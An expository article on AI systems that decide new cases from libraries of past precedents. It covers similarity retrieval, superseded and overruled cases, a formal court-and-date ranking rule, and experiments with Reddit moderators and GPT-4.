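# Conflicting, outdated and overruled precedents in AI case libraries

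## How an AI judge uses past cases, and how the cases can mislead it

Some AI systems decide new cases by looking up old ones. A case can be a lawsuit, a refund request, a reported post, or a question that a chatbot perhaps should not answer. Courts, refund desks and content-moderation teams keep records of their past decisions, and a language model can search these records for guidance. A searchable collection of past cases, with each decision and often the reasons for it, is a *case library*. A past case used as a ground for deciding a new one is a *precedent*. A system that retrieves similar past cases when a new one arrives, and bases its decision on them, is a *retrieval-guided judge*.

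Case libraries grow over years, as different people make the decisions, policies change, and higher authorities sometimes overrule earlier decisions. A search can therefore return cases that contradict each other or that nobody should still follow. It can also return cases that resemble the new one in everything but the one fact that matters.

### Why use cases at all

The more common way to tell an AI system how to behave is to write rules. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model grades answers against it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo's 2025 article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, applies an old concern about legal rules to this approach. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart identified two ways to tell people in advance how to act, rules and precedent. Hart thought rules alone could not settle every case, because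 ordinary language has an "open texture". A ban on vehicles in the park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's scooter, and disputes arise over cases like the scooter. A principle such as "do what is good for humanity" leaves nearly every case unclear. Anthropic's researchers found that a model trained on roughly that one principle behaved rather well, but they conceded that it left the interpretation to the model.

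Decided cases settle some of the questions in the fringe, and they can also be easier to agree on than a general theory. Caputo draws here on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people who would never agree on a theory of justice can still agree on how a particular dispute should come out. Most people would accept that an internet service should treat children differently from adults, even if their reasons differ.

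Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed building a case library like this for AI to complement written principles. They began with 33 legal questions, many of them from a Reddit advice forum. One came from the owner of a mobile-game company that sold its users' data and wanted a legal strategy. In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered which kind of reply would suit each question, such as a refusal, a general answer or a specific answer citing the law, and named the facts that would change their minds. For the game company, these included where it operated and whether minors played. GPT-4 then wrote variants of the question, changing one of these facts at a time. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each reply would be. A question with no close precedent is added to the library as a new case. The library is separate from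 the model, so several models can use it.

Feng and colleagues proposed this design but did not test whether it made a model behave better. The nearest evidence comes from *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave three open models either a long list of safety rules or a brief instruction with illustrative cases. The cases did better on every measure of harmlessness, though often by a small margin. When harmful requests were disguised, both kinds of instruction could make a model more harmful. Under one such attack, a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters scored 38 for harmfulness with no instructions, 64 with the rules and 58 with the cases. Training the same model on case-based reasoning lowered the score to 28, compared with 34 for training on rules. Jin and colleagues picked their cases in advance, so the result supports learning from examples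 but does not test retrieval from a library.

Cases do not by themselves show which of their facts matter. Hart imagined a father who teaches his son to bare his head in church by taking off his own hat. The boy still has to work out which parts of his father's behavior to copy. Sunstein argues that everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways, so nobody can reason from cases without some idea of which resemblances count. Feng and colleagues let experts supply that idea. Caputo objects that this gives the choice to a small group and still does not settle how a model will extend the cases to a new one. On this view, rules and cases need each other, because rules get their content from examples and examples are no use until something marks the relevant facts.

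Courts treat some precedents as *binding*, which means a judge must follow them even when she thinks they are wrong. She may consider other precedents but doesn't have to follow them. Designers of AI case libraries often want past decisions to be less than binding, so that the written policy takes priority and the decisions help apply it consistently.

### From a new case to a decision

Retrieval comes first and decision second, as Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, explain in their study of AI tools for legal research. In the usual set-up, a program called an embedding model turns the text of the new case into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It has already done the same for every case in the library. Texts that use language in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions, and the standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle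 between them. For a new case with vector **q** and a stored case with vector **c**,

similarity(**q**, **c**) = (**q** · **c**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**c**‖),

where the top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. A score of 1 means the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little in common. The system ranks the library by this score and fetches the *k* highest cases. The number *k* is the *retrieval depth*.

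The system then places the fetched cases in the model's prompt, next to the new case and usually the written policy, and the model decides. The image-moderation system in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) uses *k* = 1. Its prompt contains the reasoning and the policy from the closest precedent, and the model judges whether the new image breaks the rules. Other systems decide by a vote over the fetched cases.

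Past decisions strongly influence an AI judge's new ones, at least in close calls. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models a written policy, a request and three past cases, and told them to decide by the policy. In one test, a customer wanted a refund for a video game after three hours of play, but the policy guaranteed refunds only below two hours and left the rest to discretion. When the past cases were near-copies of the request marked "deny", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six tries. It approved the refund six times out of six after Yao and colleagues changed only the three labels to "approve".

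Across 65 such requests, the switch raised approvals by 42 percentage points. The effect shrank to about 9 points when the precedents were near-copies of some other request under the same policy. The facts of the precedents had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, the model approved the new request 26 points less often when the precedents deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak beside them. Yao and colleagues had picked requests on which DeepSeek wavered, and they found much smaller effects, or none they could establish, on clearer ones. A wrong decision in the library therefore does its damage in close calls, where designers most want precedents to help, and the damage is greatest when the stored case closely matches the new one.

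### What the similarity score leaves out

A cosine score depends only on the text of the query and the text of the past case, so it can't reflect whether later events have made the case invalid. When a higher court overturns a decision, the decision's text doesn't change, so neither does its vector or its score against any query. The same is true of a moderation ruling when the policy changes.

Measurements support this, and they also show that a contradiction can score closer to the original than a paraphrase does. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared stored facts with later statements that either reworded or contradicted them. The contradictions scored slightly higher for similarity (0.81 on average) than the paraphrases (0.80). A contradiction may change only one number, as in "the timeout is 1800 seconds" and "the timeout is 3600 seconds", whereas a paraphrase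 may change most of the words. The test had only 98 pairs, and Yadav makes a product that addresses the problem, but the explanation is simple and others have found the problem too. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a safety check meant to catch rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. Two sentences that matched except for "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The check raised an alarm only below 0.60, and it missed all 56 altered instructions.

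Better embedding models can fix part of this problem. The best two models Frias tested could usually tell a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared about as many words with the original. A reversal at least contains words a model can detect, such as "withhold" in place of "administer". But a decision's text doesn't show that it was later overruled, so a search can't use that fact until somebody records it. Yadav notes that ordinary retrieval systems can pick the current version by reading tags such as "[OUTDATED]", and that removing a tag from an earlier test cut their accuracy by up to 14 points.

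### One question and three precedents

In this invented example, a company runs an assistant that answers questions about the law, and human reviewers add decided cases to its library. Until the end of February, company policy required the assistant to refuse every question about a user's own dispute. A revision that took effect on 1 March allows it to give adults general information about their disputes but requires it to send anyone under 18 to a human adviser. In June, an adult tenant writes that her landlord has kept her deposit for two months and asks what she can do. The system fetches three cases.

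| Date of stored case | Who asked about a withheld deposit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January | An adult tenant | Refuse |
| April | An adult tenant | Give general information |
| May | A tenant aged 17 | Refuse and refer to an adviser |

The right decision is to give general information. A majority vote leads to a refusal, two to one, and so does following the newest case. Discarding everything from before March leaves a tie. The system gets the right answer for the right reason only if it sets aside both the January case, because the policy changed, and the May case, because of the tenant's age.

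The January refusal was right when the reviewer made it, but it is now *superseded* because the policy has changed. To handle such changes, a library can give each case a *validity interval*, with an explicit start and, where known, an end, and fetch only cases in force on the relevant date. That date may be in the past. If a user complains in June about the refusal she received in January, the judge needs to consult the old case, which is a reason not to delete it. The date a change took effect may also differ from the date somebody entered it, and *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) makes this distinction a test for legal retrieval systems. A revision rarely affects every case, so a blanket cut-off in March would throw away precedents that are still valid, such as a January refusal to help forge a landlord's signature.

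Another remedy is *relabelling*, or changing the stored decision to match the new policy. In *Case as Judge* (2026), human moderators search for the affected cases and relabel them. Software might do some of this work. Yao and colleagues had a second model re-decide each fetched case from its facts before it was passed to the first model. They tested this on wrongly recorded decisions. By their main measure, it removed an estimated 31 to 50 percent of the harm, which fell short of their 70 percent goal, and the uncertainty was wide.

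Suppose instead that in May the company's appeals panel, which has authority over the reviewers, declares that nobody should follow the April decision because the reply went beyond general information. The panel has *overruled* it. The policy has not changed, and the April case is newer than the revision, so a filter based on policy dates would not exclude it. The library needs a link from the panel's decision to the April one. It also needs a record of who has authority over whom, because the April case would still stand if a reviewer of equal rank had written the same criticism. Lawyers check for overruled cases with a *citator*, a service that records how later courts have treated a decision and flags decisions that are no longer safe to rely on. Magesh and colleagues show that Lexis+ AI, a commercial research product, missed such a link when it answered a question about abortion law with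 the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

Valid cases can also disagree. Suppose the appeals panel never met, and in April a second reviewer refused an adult tenant's question on the same facts as the first reviewer's case. Both decisions came after the revision, and nobody has overruled either. Better record-keeping will not remove the conflict, because the records are correct. Somebody has to supply a rule for choosing, such as preferring the more senior reviewer or the later decision, or pass the question to a person with the authority to settle it. Deleting one of the cases would hide the fact that the policy is unclear on this point.

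The refusal to the 17-year-old is recent, correct and in force, and it conflicts with no other case. It can mislead the judge only because it looks like the new case. The remedy is *distinguishing*, which means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs from it in a way that matters, while leaving it in force for the next 17-year-old who asks. The judge must compare the facts of the two cases, and it helps if the library records each case's *factors*, the recurring kinds of fact that favour one side or the other, such as being under 18. The 17-year-old may also have rented a furnished flat in a different town, and the judge can't tell from the wording of the two questions that her age matters and the furniture does not. The judge has to learn that from the policy and its reasons. Requiring a higher similarity score will not help, since her question may well be the closest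 match of the three.

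## A formal rule for ranking precedents by court and date

Courts often face conflicting precedents that are all still in force. In American courts, for example, the rule is to follow the highest court and, if that court has contradicted itself, its latest decision. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) turns this rule into a procedure exact enough for a computer to follow. The procedure was designed to check whether programs that predict the outcomes of lawsuits respect precedent, but it could also rank the cases in any library that records which court decided each case and when.

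### When a precedent forces a decision

The procedure builds on the *result model*, which the philosopher John Horty put into formal terms. The model describes a case by its factors, each of which favours either the plaintiff, who brings the lawsuit, or the defendant. A precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. For a precedent *s* that the plaintiff won and a new case *s\**, this means

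P(*s*) ⊆ P(*s\**) and D(*s\**) ⊆ D(*s*),

where P and D stand for the factors that favour the plaintiff and the defendant, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The new plaintiff has every factor the old one had, and perhaps more, while the new defendant has none that the old one lacked. If the defendant won the precedent, P and D change places.

Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, show how two precedents can conflict under this test. In both, a company sued a rival for stealing a trade secret. The company had taken steps to protect the secret, but anyone could work it out by taking the product apart. In Case 1 the company had also told outsiders the secret, and it won. In Case 2 the company had told nobody and the rival had obtained the secret by deception, but the company lost. Case 3 is new and has all four facts: protection,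 deception, disclosure to outsiders and a product that anyone can take apart. Under Case 1, the company must win, because the only added fact is the deception, which favours the company, but under Case 2 the rival must win, because the only added fact is the disclosure, which favours the rival.

Horty's model avoids this problem by assuming a *consistent* library, in which no past decision went against an outcome that another one forced. Case 2 breaks this assumption, because the company had a stronger case than in Case 1 and still lost. The model needs the assumption because a new decision counts as respecting precedent only if the library is still consistent once the decision is added (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022, *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*). If the library already contains a contradiction, it stays inconsistent whatever the judge decides,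 so no decision can respect precedent. The assumption also rules out every conflict over a new case, because two precedents can force opposite outcomes there only if they already contradict each other, as Di Florio and colleagues prove.

Real case libraries contain conflicting precedents. Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (2025), applied the result model to 201 American court opinions on whether police had good enough grounds to keep holding a driver they suspected of carrying drugs. Judging by how often their methods could give an answer, at least one precedent applied in about 86 percent of all test cases and the applicable precedents all agreed in about 69 percent, so roughly one test case in six faced a conflict.

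Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), drops the assumption that the case library is consistent. Each case shows which reasons the court ranked above others, and a judge can derive consistent duties even when some of these rankings clash. Broughton, in *Vertical precedents in formal models of precedential constraint* (2019), adds a hierarchy of courts. If several decisions by higher courts apply, a lower court must follow the most recent one from the highest of those courts. However, if a past court disobeyed a higher one, Broughton's model can't force any outcome in a new case. Di Florio and colleagues treat the disobedient decision as a mistake with limited effects, so the rest of the library can still be used.

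### Rank, time and two ways to lose force

Di Florio and colleagues use a simplified version of the civil courts of England and Wales. The Supreme Court stands at the top, above the Court of Appeal, the High Court and the County Courts. Four relations describe the system:

- *c* H *c′* means that court *c* ranks above court *c′*. One court ranks above all the others, and the courts above any given court form a single chain of command.
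- *c* B *c′* means that the decisions of *c* bind *c′*. Higher courts bind lower ones, and no court binds a higher or unrelated one. Some courts also bind themselves. In symbols, H ⊆ B ⊆ H ∪ I, where I pairs each court with itself.
- *s* ≤ *s′* means that case *s′* did not come before case *s*. Two cases from the same day or week can count as simultaneous, because a court can't follow a ruling whose reasons are not yet public.
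- O(*c′*, *c* | *s′*) means that court *c′*, when it decides case *s′*, has the power to overrule court *c*. It has this power if it ranks above *c*. It also has it if *c* and *c′* are the same court and the conditions for departing from its own precedents hold. The UK Supreme Court, for instance, usually sits with more judges than normal when it overrules itself.

A binding precedent for a new case is a relevant, strictly earlier case from a court whose decisions bind the court hearing the new case. In the examples, "relevant" means that the precedent forces an outcome under the result model, but the definitions also work with other tests of relevance.

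One of the two ways a precedent can lose its force is by being *overruled*. This happens when the precedent is relevant to a later case, the court decides that case the other way, and the court has the power to do so. No express statement is required. The US Supreme Court expressly overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick* in *Lawrence v. Texas*, an example from Broughton, but the procedure infers an overruling from the courts, dates, factors and outcomes alone. This inference is reasonable under the result model, because any case that overrules a precedent in this sense would also have forced the opposite outcome on the precedent's own facts.

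A court may also decide against a binding precedent that it has no power to overrule. Lawyers call such a decision *per incuriam* if the court did not know of the binding authority. The formal definition cannot account for what a judge knew, so it compares the decision with the precedent the court should have followed, which is the latest one from the highest court. If two such precedents have the same date but opposite outcomes, the court could not have followed both, so its decision does not count as a mistake.

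A court may ignore its own per incuriam decisions but not those of a higher court. The Court of Appeal has followed the first part of this rule since *Young v. Bristol Aeroplane Co.* in 1944. In *Cassell v. Broome*, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, affirmed that its decisions bound the Court of Appeal even if they were per incuriam.

A court's departure from its own earlier decision is legitimate if the court departed because that decision was itself per incuriam. The procedure therefore has to trace each decision back through the precedents behind it until it reaches cases that had no binding precedents.

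### The procedure

To decide a new case, the court works through five steps:

1. Collect the relevant earlier cases from courts that bind it.
2. Remove those that a later case has overruled. If the court is free to depart from its own precedents in this case, remove those as well.
3. Remove the court's own per incuriam decisions.
4. Of the cases that remain, keep only those from the highest court.
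5. Follow the latest of these.

Di Florio and colleagues call the last two steps the *temporal hierarchical principle*. Rank comes before date, so an older Supreme Court decision takes precedence over a newer one from the Court of Appeal.

The main example has five past cases and a new one, *s\**, before the High Court. The letters *p*, *q* and *r* stand for factors that favour the plaintiff, and *t* and *v* for factors that favour the defendant.

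| Case, from oldest to newest | Court | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | Supreme Court | *p* | *t*, *v* | Plaintiff |
| *s2* | Court of Appeal | *p*, *r* | *t*, *v* | Plaintiff |
| *s3* | Supreme Court, free to overrule itself | *p*, *r* | *t*, *v* | Defendant |
| *s4* | Court of Appeal | *p* | *t*, *v* | Plaintiff |
| *s5* | Court of Appeal | *p*, *q* | *t* | Defendant |
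| *s\** | High Court | *p*, *q* | *t*, *v* | Undecided |

Only three of the five cases are relevant to *s\**. The plaintiff in *s2* won with the help of *r*, which the new plaintiff lacks. The defendant in *s3* won against *p* and *r*, but the new plaintiff has *q*, which the Supreme Court did not weigh in *s3*. That leaves *s1* and *s4*, which favour the plaintiff, and *s5*, which favours the defendant. The plaintiff would win a majority vote among these three.

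Step 2 removes *s1*. The plaintiff in *s3* had everything the plaintiff in *s1* had, and more, but the Supreme Court still found for the defendant. The court was free to depart from its own precedents, so *s3* overruled *s1*.

In the next case, *s4*, the Court of Appeal had to follow *s3*, in which the defendant had won with the same two factors against a stronger plaintiff. It found for the plaintiff anyway, so *s4* is per incuriam. In *s5*, the decision in *s4* pointed to a win for the plaintiff, but the Court of Appeal could ignore its own mistake. No other precedent bound it, because *s3* had overruled *s1* and did not itself apply to a defendant without *v*, so the decision in *s5* was legitimate.

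The High Court, by contrast, ranks below the Court of Appeal, so it must treat *s4* as binding even though *s4* ignored the Supreme Court. Step 3 removes nothing, and step 4 keeps both *s4* and *s5* because they come from the same court. In step 5 the later case prevails, so the High Court follows *s5* and the defendant wins.

The High Court reaches a legitimate precedent here only because the mistaken decision, *s4*, came first. If *s4* had come after *s5*, the High Court would have had to follow *s4* and find for the plaintiff. On the same facts, the Court of Appeal would have removed *s4* as its own mistake, followed *s5* and found for the defendant. The defendant could then have lost in the High Court and won on appeal without any change in the law or the facts.

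Di Florio and colleagues prove that, under the result model and with no ties in date, whenever binding precedents from the highest relevant court still conflict after step 3, at least one of them is per incuriam. Step 5 therefore always involves at least one mistaken decision, and the dates do not show which decision is mistaken. Step 5 gives a lower court a clear instruction, but correcting the mistake is still up to the courts above it.

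### When the rule gives one answer

The procedure gives a single answer if at least one binding precedent survives steps 2 and 3 and no two survivors from the highest court have the same date. Step 4 then leaves at least one case, and because the remaining cases all have different dates, exactly one is the latest. This holds for any test of relevance, not only the result model.

If no binding precedent survives, the procedure gives no answer and the court is free to decide. If the latest cases from the highest court are simultaneous and disagree, the procedure returns both outcomes. Such ties are more common when the library records time by the week. Recording it by the minute removes nearly all of them, but can make a decision-maker appear to have ignored a ruling that nobody had yet had a chance to read.

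### Later versions

The 2025 modal-logic paper fixes a gap in the treatment of overruling. Suppose the Court of Appeal departs from a High Court decision but ignores a relevant Supreme Court decision. Under the 2024 definitions, the High Court decision is overruled. Under the 2025 definitions, the Court of Appeal's decision is per incuriam and cannot overrule anything, so the High Court decision regains its force. The 2025 version also simplifies the rule for when a court can overrule itself. The 2024 version settled this case by case, while the 2025 version allows it only if the court's own decisions do not bind it.

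In the same paper, Di Florio and colleagues turn the definitions into a formal language with a set of axioms. They prove that the axioms are sound and complete, meaning that they yield every statement that holds in all systems of courts and cases of this kind, and no others. One formula expresses that precedent forces a particular outcome in a named case. In principle, a program could use this formula to check another program's prediction, but the paper gives only the theory.

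Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2026), in *Rule-based Classifier Models*, break each decision into the smaller conclusions that led to it. A court might decide first whether a company had protected its information, then whether the information was a secret, and then who should win. This means a precedent can lose its force on one issue and keep it on another. In their example, the lowest of three courts has a new case that turns on two disputed issues. The highest court has overruled the middle court on one issue, and the lowest court once ignored the highest court on the other. The new case follows the highest court on both, and the lowest court's old decision is faulty only on the issue where it ignored the highest court. A conflict over a minor issue may not matter if the final outcome is the same either way.

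This version suits case libraries better, because reviewers often get one part of a decision wrong. A moderator may misjudge whether a post is satire and still be right that it reveals someone's address. But the library must then store the reasoning behind each decision step by step, which takes more work than storing only the outcome.

### Newest first or oldest first

Di Florio and colleagues defend the preference for later decisions by arguing that political, economic or social change can alter a court's approach. Broughton gives a narrower reason. American lower courts follow the later of two conflicting Supreme Court decisions because they assume the Court meant to limit or overrule the earlier one. This reason does not apply when the Court meant to do neither.

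The federal courts of appeals do the opposite with their own decisions. Three-judge panels decide most appeals, and in nearly all of these courts a panel cannot overrule an earlier panel. When two panels have contradicted each other, the next panel must generally follow the older decision, because the later panel had no right to depart from it. To change course, the court has to call a special session of all its active judges. Broughton uses newest-first for every conflict within a higher court to keep the model simple, but calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and says that a full account of American practice needs both rules.

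The 2024 procedure reproduces part of this pattern. If a court that cannot overrule itself has contradicted itself, and no other precedent is involved, the later decision is per incuriam and the court follows the earlier one. A lower court must still follow the later one.

Ranking the newest decision first is defensible when the later decision-maker had the power to change the earlier decision and can be presumed to have known about it. A company's appeals panel meets both conditions when it reverses itself, but a reviewer who contradicts a colleague of equal rank does not. If one reviewer refuses a request that the other granted a week earlier, the second may simply never have seen the first decision.

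Newest-first also makes outcomes less stable. One new decision from the highest body outweighs any number of earlier ones, so a single mistake can change the result of every later case it applies to. The US Supreme Court says it needs a "special justification" to depart from its own precedents, partly because people may have arranged their affairs around them. Users may likewise have relied on twenty consistent answers when the twenty-first accidentally reverses them. Oldest-first protects these users, but it also preserves an early mistake until somebody with the power to overrule it does so. A company that adopts it needs its own equivalent of the full court, which has to meet often enough to correct mistakes promptly. Other systems weight cases by age instead of ranking them strictly.

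### What a case library would have to record

The rule needs more information than most case libraries hold, and the factors are the hardest part. Broughton points out that car crashes and oil spills do not come with legal labels, and that courts often escape an unwelcome precedent by describing the facts differently. Morello and colleagues studied opinions in which human annotators had marked which of 18 factors were present. One factor was that the contents of the vehicle suggested drugs. Strong signs, such as a powerful smell of marijuana, tended to appear in cases that the police won, and weaker ones, such as syringes, in cases that they lost. Both kinds of sign received the same label, so some of the contradictions in the data probably came from the labels and not from the judges.

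Relevance is also all or nothing. A precedent either forces an outcome or has no influence, and a court cannot distinguish a precedent that the model counts as relevant. The procedure accepts any test of relevance, but replacing the factors with a similarity score could overrule cases by mistake, because the procedure also uses relevance to work out which cases have lost their force. For example, the assistant refused to advise a 17-year-old about a rental deposit after it had given an adult general information. If the appeals panel had made that refusal, and a high similarity score counted as relevance, the refusal would overrule the adult's case.

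The rule handles that example well when cases are described by factors. Suppose a request for general information favours answering and being under 18 favours refusing. The refusal to the 17-year-old then does not constrain the decision for an adult tenant, who lacks the factor that supported it. Two precedents remain, the January refusal under the old policy and the April answer under the new one. If the reviewers count as a single court above the assistant, the April answer prevails because it is later.

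The rule gives this answer without taking the March policy change into account. If nobody had decided an adult's case since then, the January refusal would be the only precedent, and the assistant would have to refuse again. If the reviewers' decisions also bind the reviewers themselves, the procedure classifies the April answer as per incuriam, even though that answer applied the new policy correctly. A designer could fix this by entering each policy revision as a decision of the highest body on the facts it covers. The March revision would then overrule the January refusal.

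The record of who has authority over whom can also be hard to supply. The 2024 version requires a single chain of command above every decision-maker, which many organisations lack. A legal department and a safety team may both have authority over an assistant, with neither above the other. The 2025 version permits this arrangement, but it uses dates to settle conflicts only within one court, so if the legal department and the safety team disagree, the assistant gets both answers.

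Where no court outranks another, a library can weight precedents by their track record. Morello and colleagues compared several methods that don't use ranks. They could not test preferring the newest precedent, because their data had no dates. The most cautious method answered only when all applicable precedents agreed. It answered 69 percent of cases and scored 0.84 on those, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both outcomes count equally. A majority vote answered 83 percent and scored 0.79. Their new method gives a precedent more weight the more often courts reached the same outcome when it applied. It answered 86 percent and scored 0.78.

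When Morello and colleagues filled the gaps with the more common outcome, all the methods scored between 0.73 and 0.75, and a standard machine-learning program scored 0.74. The choice of method therefore made little difference to overall accuracy, but it did matter in some individual cases. In one, a driver had seemed nervous, refused consent and given suspicious answers. Two precedents favoured the police and one favoured the driver, so a majority vote got the case wrong. The weighted method got it right because the precedent for the driver had the better record.

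A precedent's track record shows how often other courts agreed with it, not whether they had to follow it. A new ruling from the highest court has no record yet, so the weighted method has no basis for giving it more weight than any other new case. The rule of Di Florio and colleagues would rank that ruling first.

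## Reddit moderators and language models sorting past decisions

The rule for ranking precedents requires knowing which court decided each case, when, and on which factors. Moderation records often hold much less, perhaps only a comment and whether a moderator kept or removed it. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents a method for libraries like these and tests it on people and on a language model. The method uses neither rank nor date. A person or the model discards the similar past cases that do not fit, and the decisions in the remaining cases count as votes on the new one.

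### Retrieve, sort and count

An ordinary similarity search first fetches up to 15 past cases. A person or a model then compares each one with the new case and labels it "precedent" or "doesn't apply". A case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision in the new case. It doesn't apply if a critical difference means the argument for the old decision would fail in the new case. The new case may still deserve the same outcome for another reason. For instance, the involvement of a minor might change the legal argument but not the result. Nobody has to explain the label, which saves time but leaves no record of which difference mattered.

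In the third step, a program counts the decisions attached to the selected precedents and adopts the most common one. If two decisions tie, it adopts the one from the selected precedent closest to the new case.

Suppose a search returns 15 comments, of which moderators removed nine and kept six. A plain vote would remove the new comment. If the person sorting the cases rejects four of the removals, the count becomes six to five for keeping it. If she rejects only three, the count is six all, and the closest of the 12 remaining cases decides. (Other systems, such as the one in *Case as Judge*, add a threshold to the vote.)

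She might also reject all 15. Chen and Zhang give two accounts of what the program does then. In the main text, it falls back on the most common decision among all the retrieved cases. In the appendix, it treats them all as tied with no votes each, so the closest case would decide under the tie-break rule. In the example, the first version removes the comment, while the second could remove or keep it.

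The method only half solves the problem of the tenant who asked about her deposit. A careful reader would mark the May refusal as "doesn't apply", because that tenant was 17. But the January refusal concerned an adult with the same problem, so on its facts it is a precedent. The definition of "doesn't apply" refers to differences between the cases, and a change of policy is not a fact about either tenant. The January refusal therefore ties with the April answer, and the outcome depends on which of the two old questions is worded more like the new one.

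### Past cases against written rules

Chen and Zhang compared past cases with written rules on two tasks. The first was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour in personal disputes. The moderators' decisions served as the right answers. The second task was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. For this task, the right answers came from earlier raters with similar experience of toxic posts, because people who have been targets of abuse tend to rate posts differently.

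Chen and Zhang recruited 35 members of the three Reddit communities and 60 paid workers from an online platform. With the Reddit users, the experiment tested how well community members could reproduce their moderators' decisions. Each participant judged ten items with the help of either written guidelines or 15 past cases. The guidelines for the Reddit task were the ones each community had published.

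| Group | Correct with rules | Correct with past cases | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 66.7% | 90.0% | 23.3 |
| r/Games | 73.3% | 89.3% | 16.0 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 68.9% | 72.2% | 3.3 |
| Toxicity raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 56.0% | 72.1% | 16.1 |
| Toxicity raters who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 29.3% | 49.0% | 19.7 |

The gain in r/AmItheAsshole was too small to be statistically significant, but the other four were. The largest gain, in r/Coronavirus, is the least reliable because participants there judged only ten different comments in total.

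A version of GPT-4 Turbo then did the same tasks on about 100 items per group. It also covered a third group of toxicity raters, those who had neither seen toxic posts nor been targets. Chen and Zhang had found no participants for this group. Past cases beat rules in all six groups, by 9.2 to 30.0 points. On the items that both people and the model had judged, their accuracy did not differ significantly.

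Part of the advantage probably comes from gaps in the rules. Earlier research had found that moderators often apply criteria missing from their published guidelines, and past decisions can reflect these unwritten criteria. A more detailed rulebook might have reduced the advantage. Chen and Zhang also did not test rules and cases together, which is how many AI systems would use them.

Reddit members who worked from past cases also agreed with each other more. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the score rose from 0.14 to 0.74 in r/Games and from 0.35 to 0.61 in r/AmItheAsshole. Accuracy hardly improved in r/AmItheAsshole, so members there agreed more with each other but not much more with the moderators. The toxicity raters showed no such pattern.

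### Binding precedents and mere examples

Chen and Zhang call the selected precedents "binding" because the program derives the final decision from them and the participant can't override it. Participants are less constrained than a court, since they choose which cases will bind them. They can also see each case's outcome, so they could decide on an outcome first and then select the cases that support it. They are bound only when all the retrieved cases have the same outcome.

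Chen and Zhang also asked participants for their own decisions after they had sorted the cases, to test whether even this weak constraint mattered. In these free decisions, the precedents served as examples that participants could follow or ignore. In r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole, free decisions could be as accurate as binding ones at the right retrieval depth, and were generally more accurate than decisions made with the written rules. In r/Coronavirus and both toxicity groups, free decisions did much worse and were often no more accurate than decisions made with rules.

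The same people had read and sorted the same cases, so those three groups lost accuracy between sorting the cases and making the final decision. A simple explanation for the toxicity raters is that their task was to match a group's ratings, so participants who read the precedents and disagreed with the group were counted as wrong. Binding precedents stop a decision-maker from substituting her own view, which helps if the past decisions are right but prevents her from correcting them if they are wrong.

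Only people took part in this comparison. The language model labelled the cases and the program did the rest, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a model could ignore the precedents it had selected, as a retrieval-guided judge usually can.

### How much the sorting adds

The gains over written rules might come from the sorting or simply from retrieving similar cases. To separate the two, Chen and Zhang let all the retrieved cases vote without any sorting, a method known as *k*-nearest neighbours. Compared with this vote, the participants' sorting made no significant difference to accuracy, and the model's sorting added little, if anything.

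This is partly because sorting changes the outcome of the vote only if it removes enough cases from the winning side, and most retrieved cases were already good guides. Sorting did make the results steadier for a few numbers of retrieved cases where the plain vote did badly, such as three in r/Coronavirus and ten in r/Games, probably because people discarded irrelevant cases. Chen and Zhang conclude that improving the quality of the stored precedents may help more than sorting them.

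The model also answered an easier question than the method's definitions suggest. Under its instructions, a past decision was relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment". A case that a judge ought to distinguish easily meets that test, as the refusal to the 17-year-old does. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can distinguish precedents, an ability other researchers have tested more directly with cases described by their factors.

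Chen and Zhang also calculated an upper limit, the *oracle*, which gives the right answer whenever at least one retrieved case has the right decision. With 15 cases and only two possible decisions, this standard is generous, because one correct case among 14 wrong ones is enough. No real sorter could count on finding that case, so the gap between the oracle and the actual results overstates how much the results could improve with better sorting.

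Retrieving more cases did not always help. For the toxicity raters who had been targets of abuse, accuracy fell steadily as the number of cases used rose above one, with or without sorting. The posts and retrieved cases were the same for the other group of raters, and only the stored ratings differed. Chen and Zhang suggest that people who have been targets may be more sensitive to context, so their rating of a slightly different post is a worse guide to how they would rate the new one.

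### Relying on the closest case

The image-moderation system in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* uses only one precedent for each image. Each record in its library contains an image, a caption, a policy, a label for whether the image breaks that policy, and a rationale for the decision. People supply the labels, and a model writes the captions and rationales.

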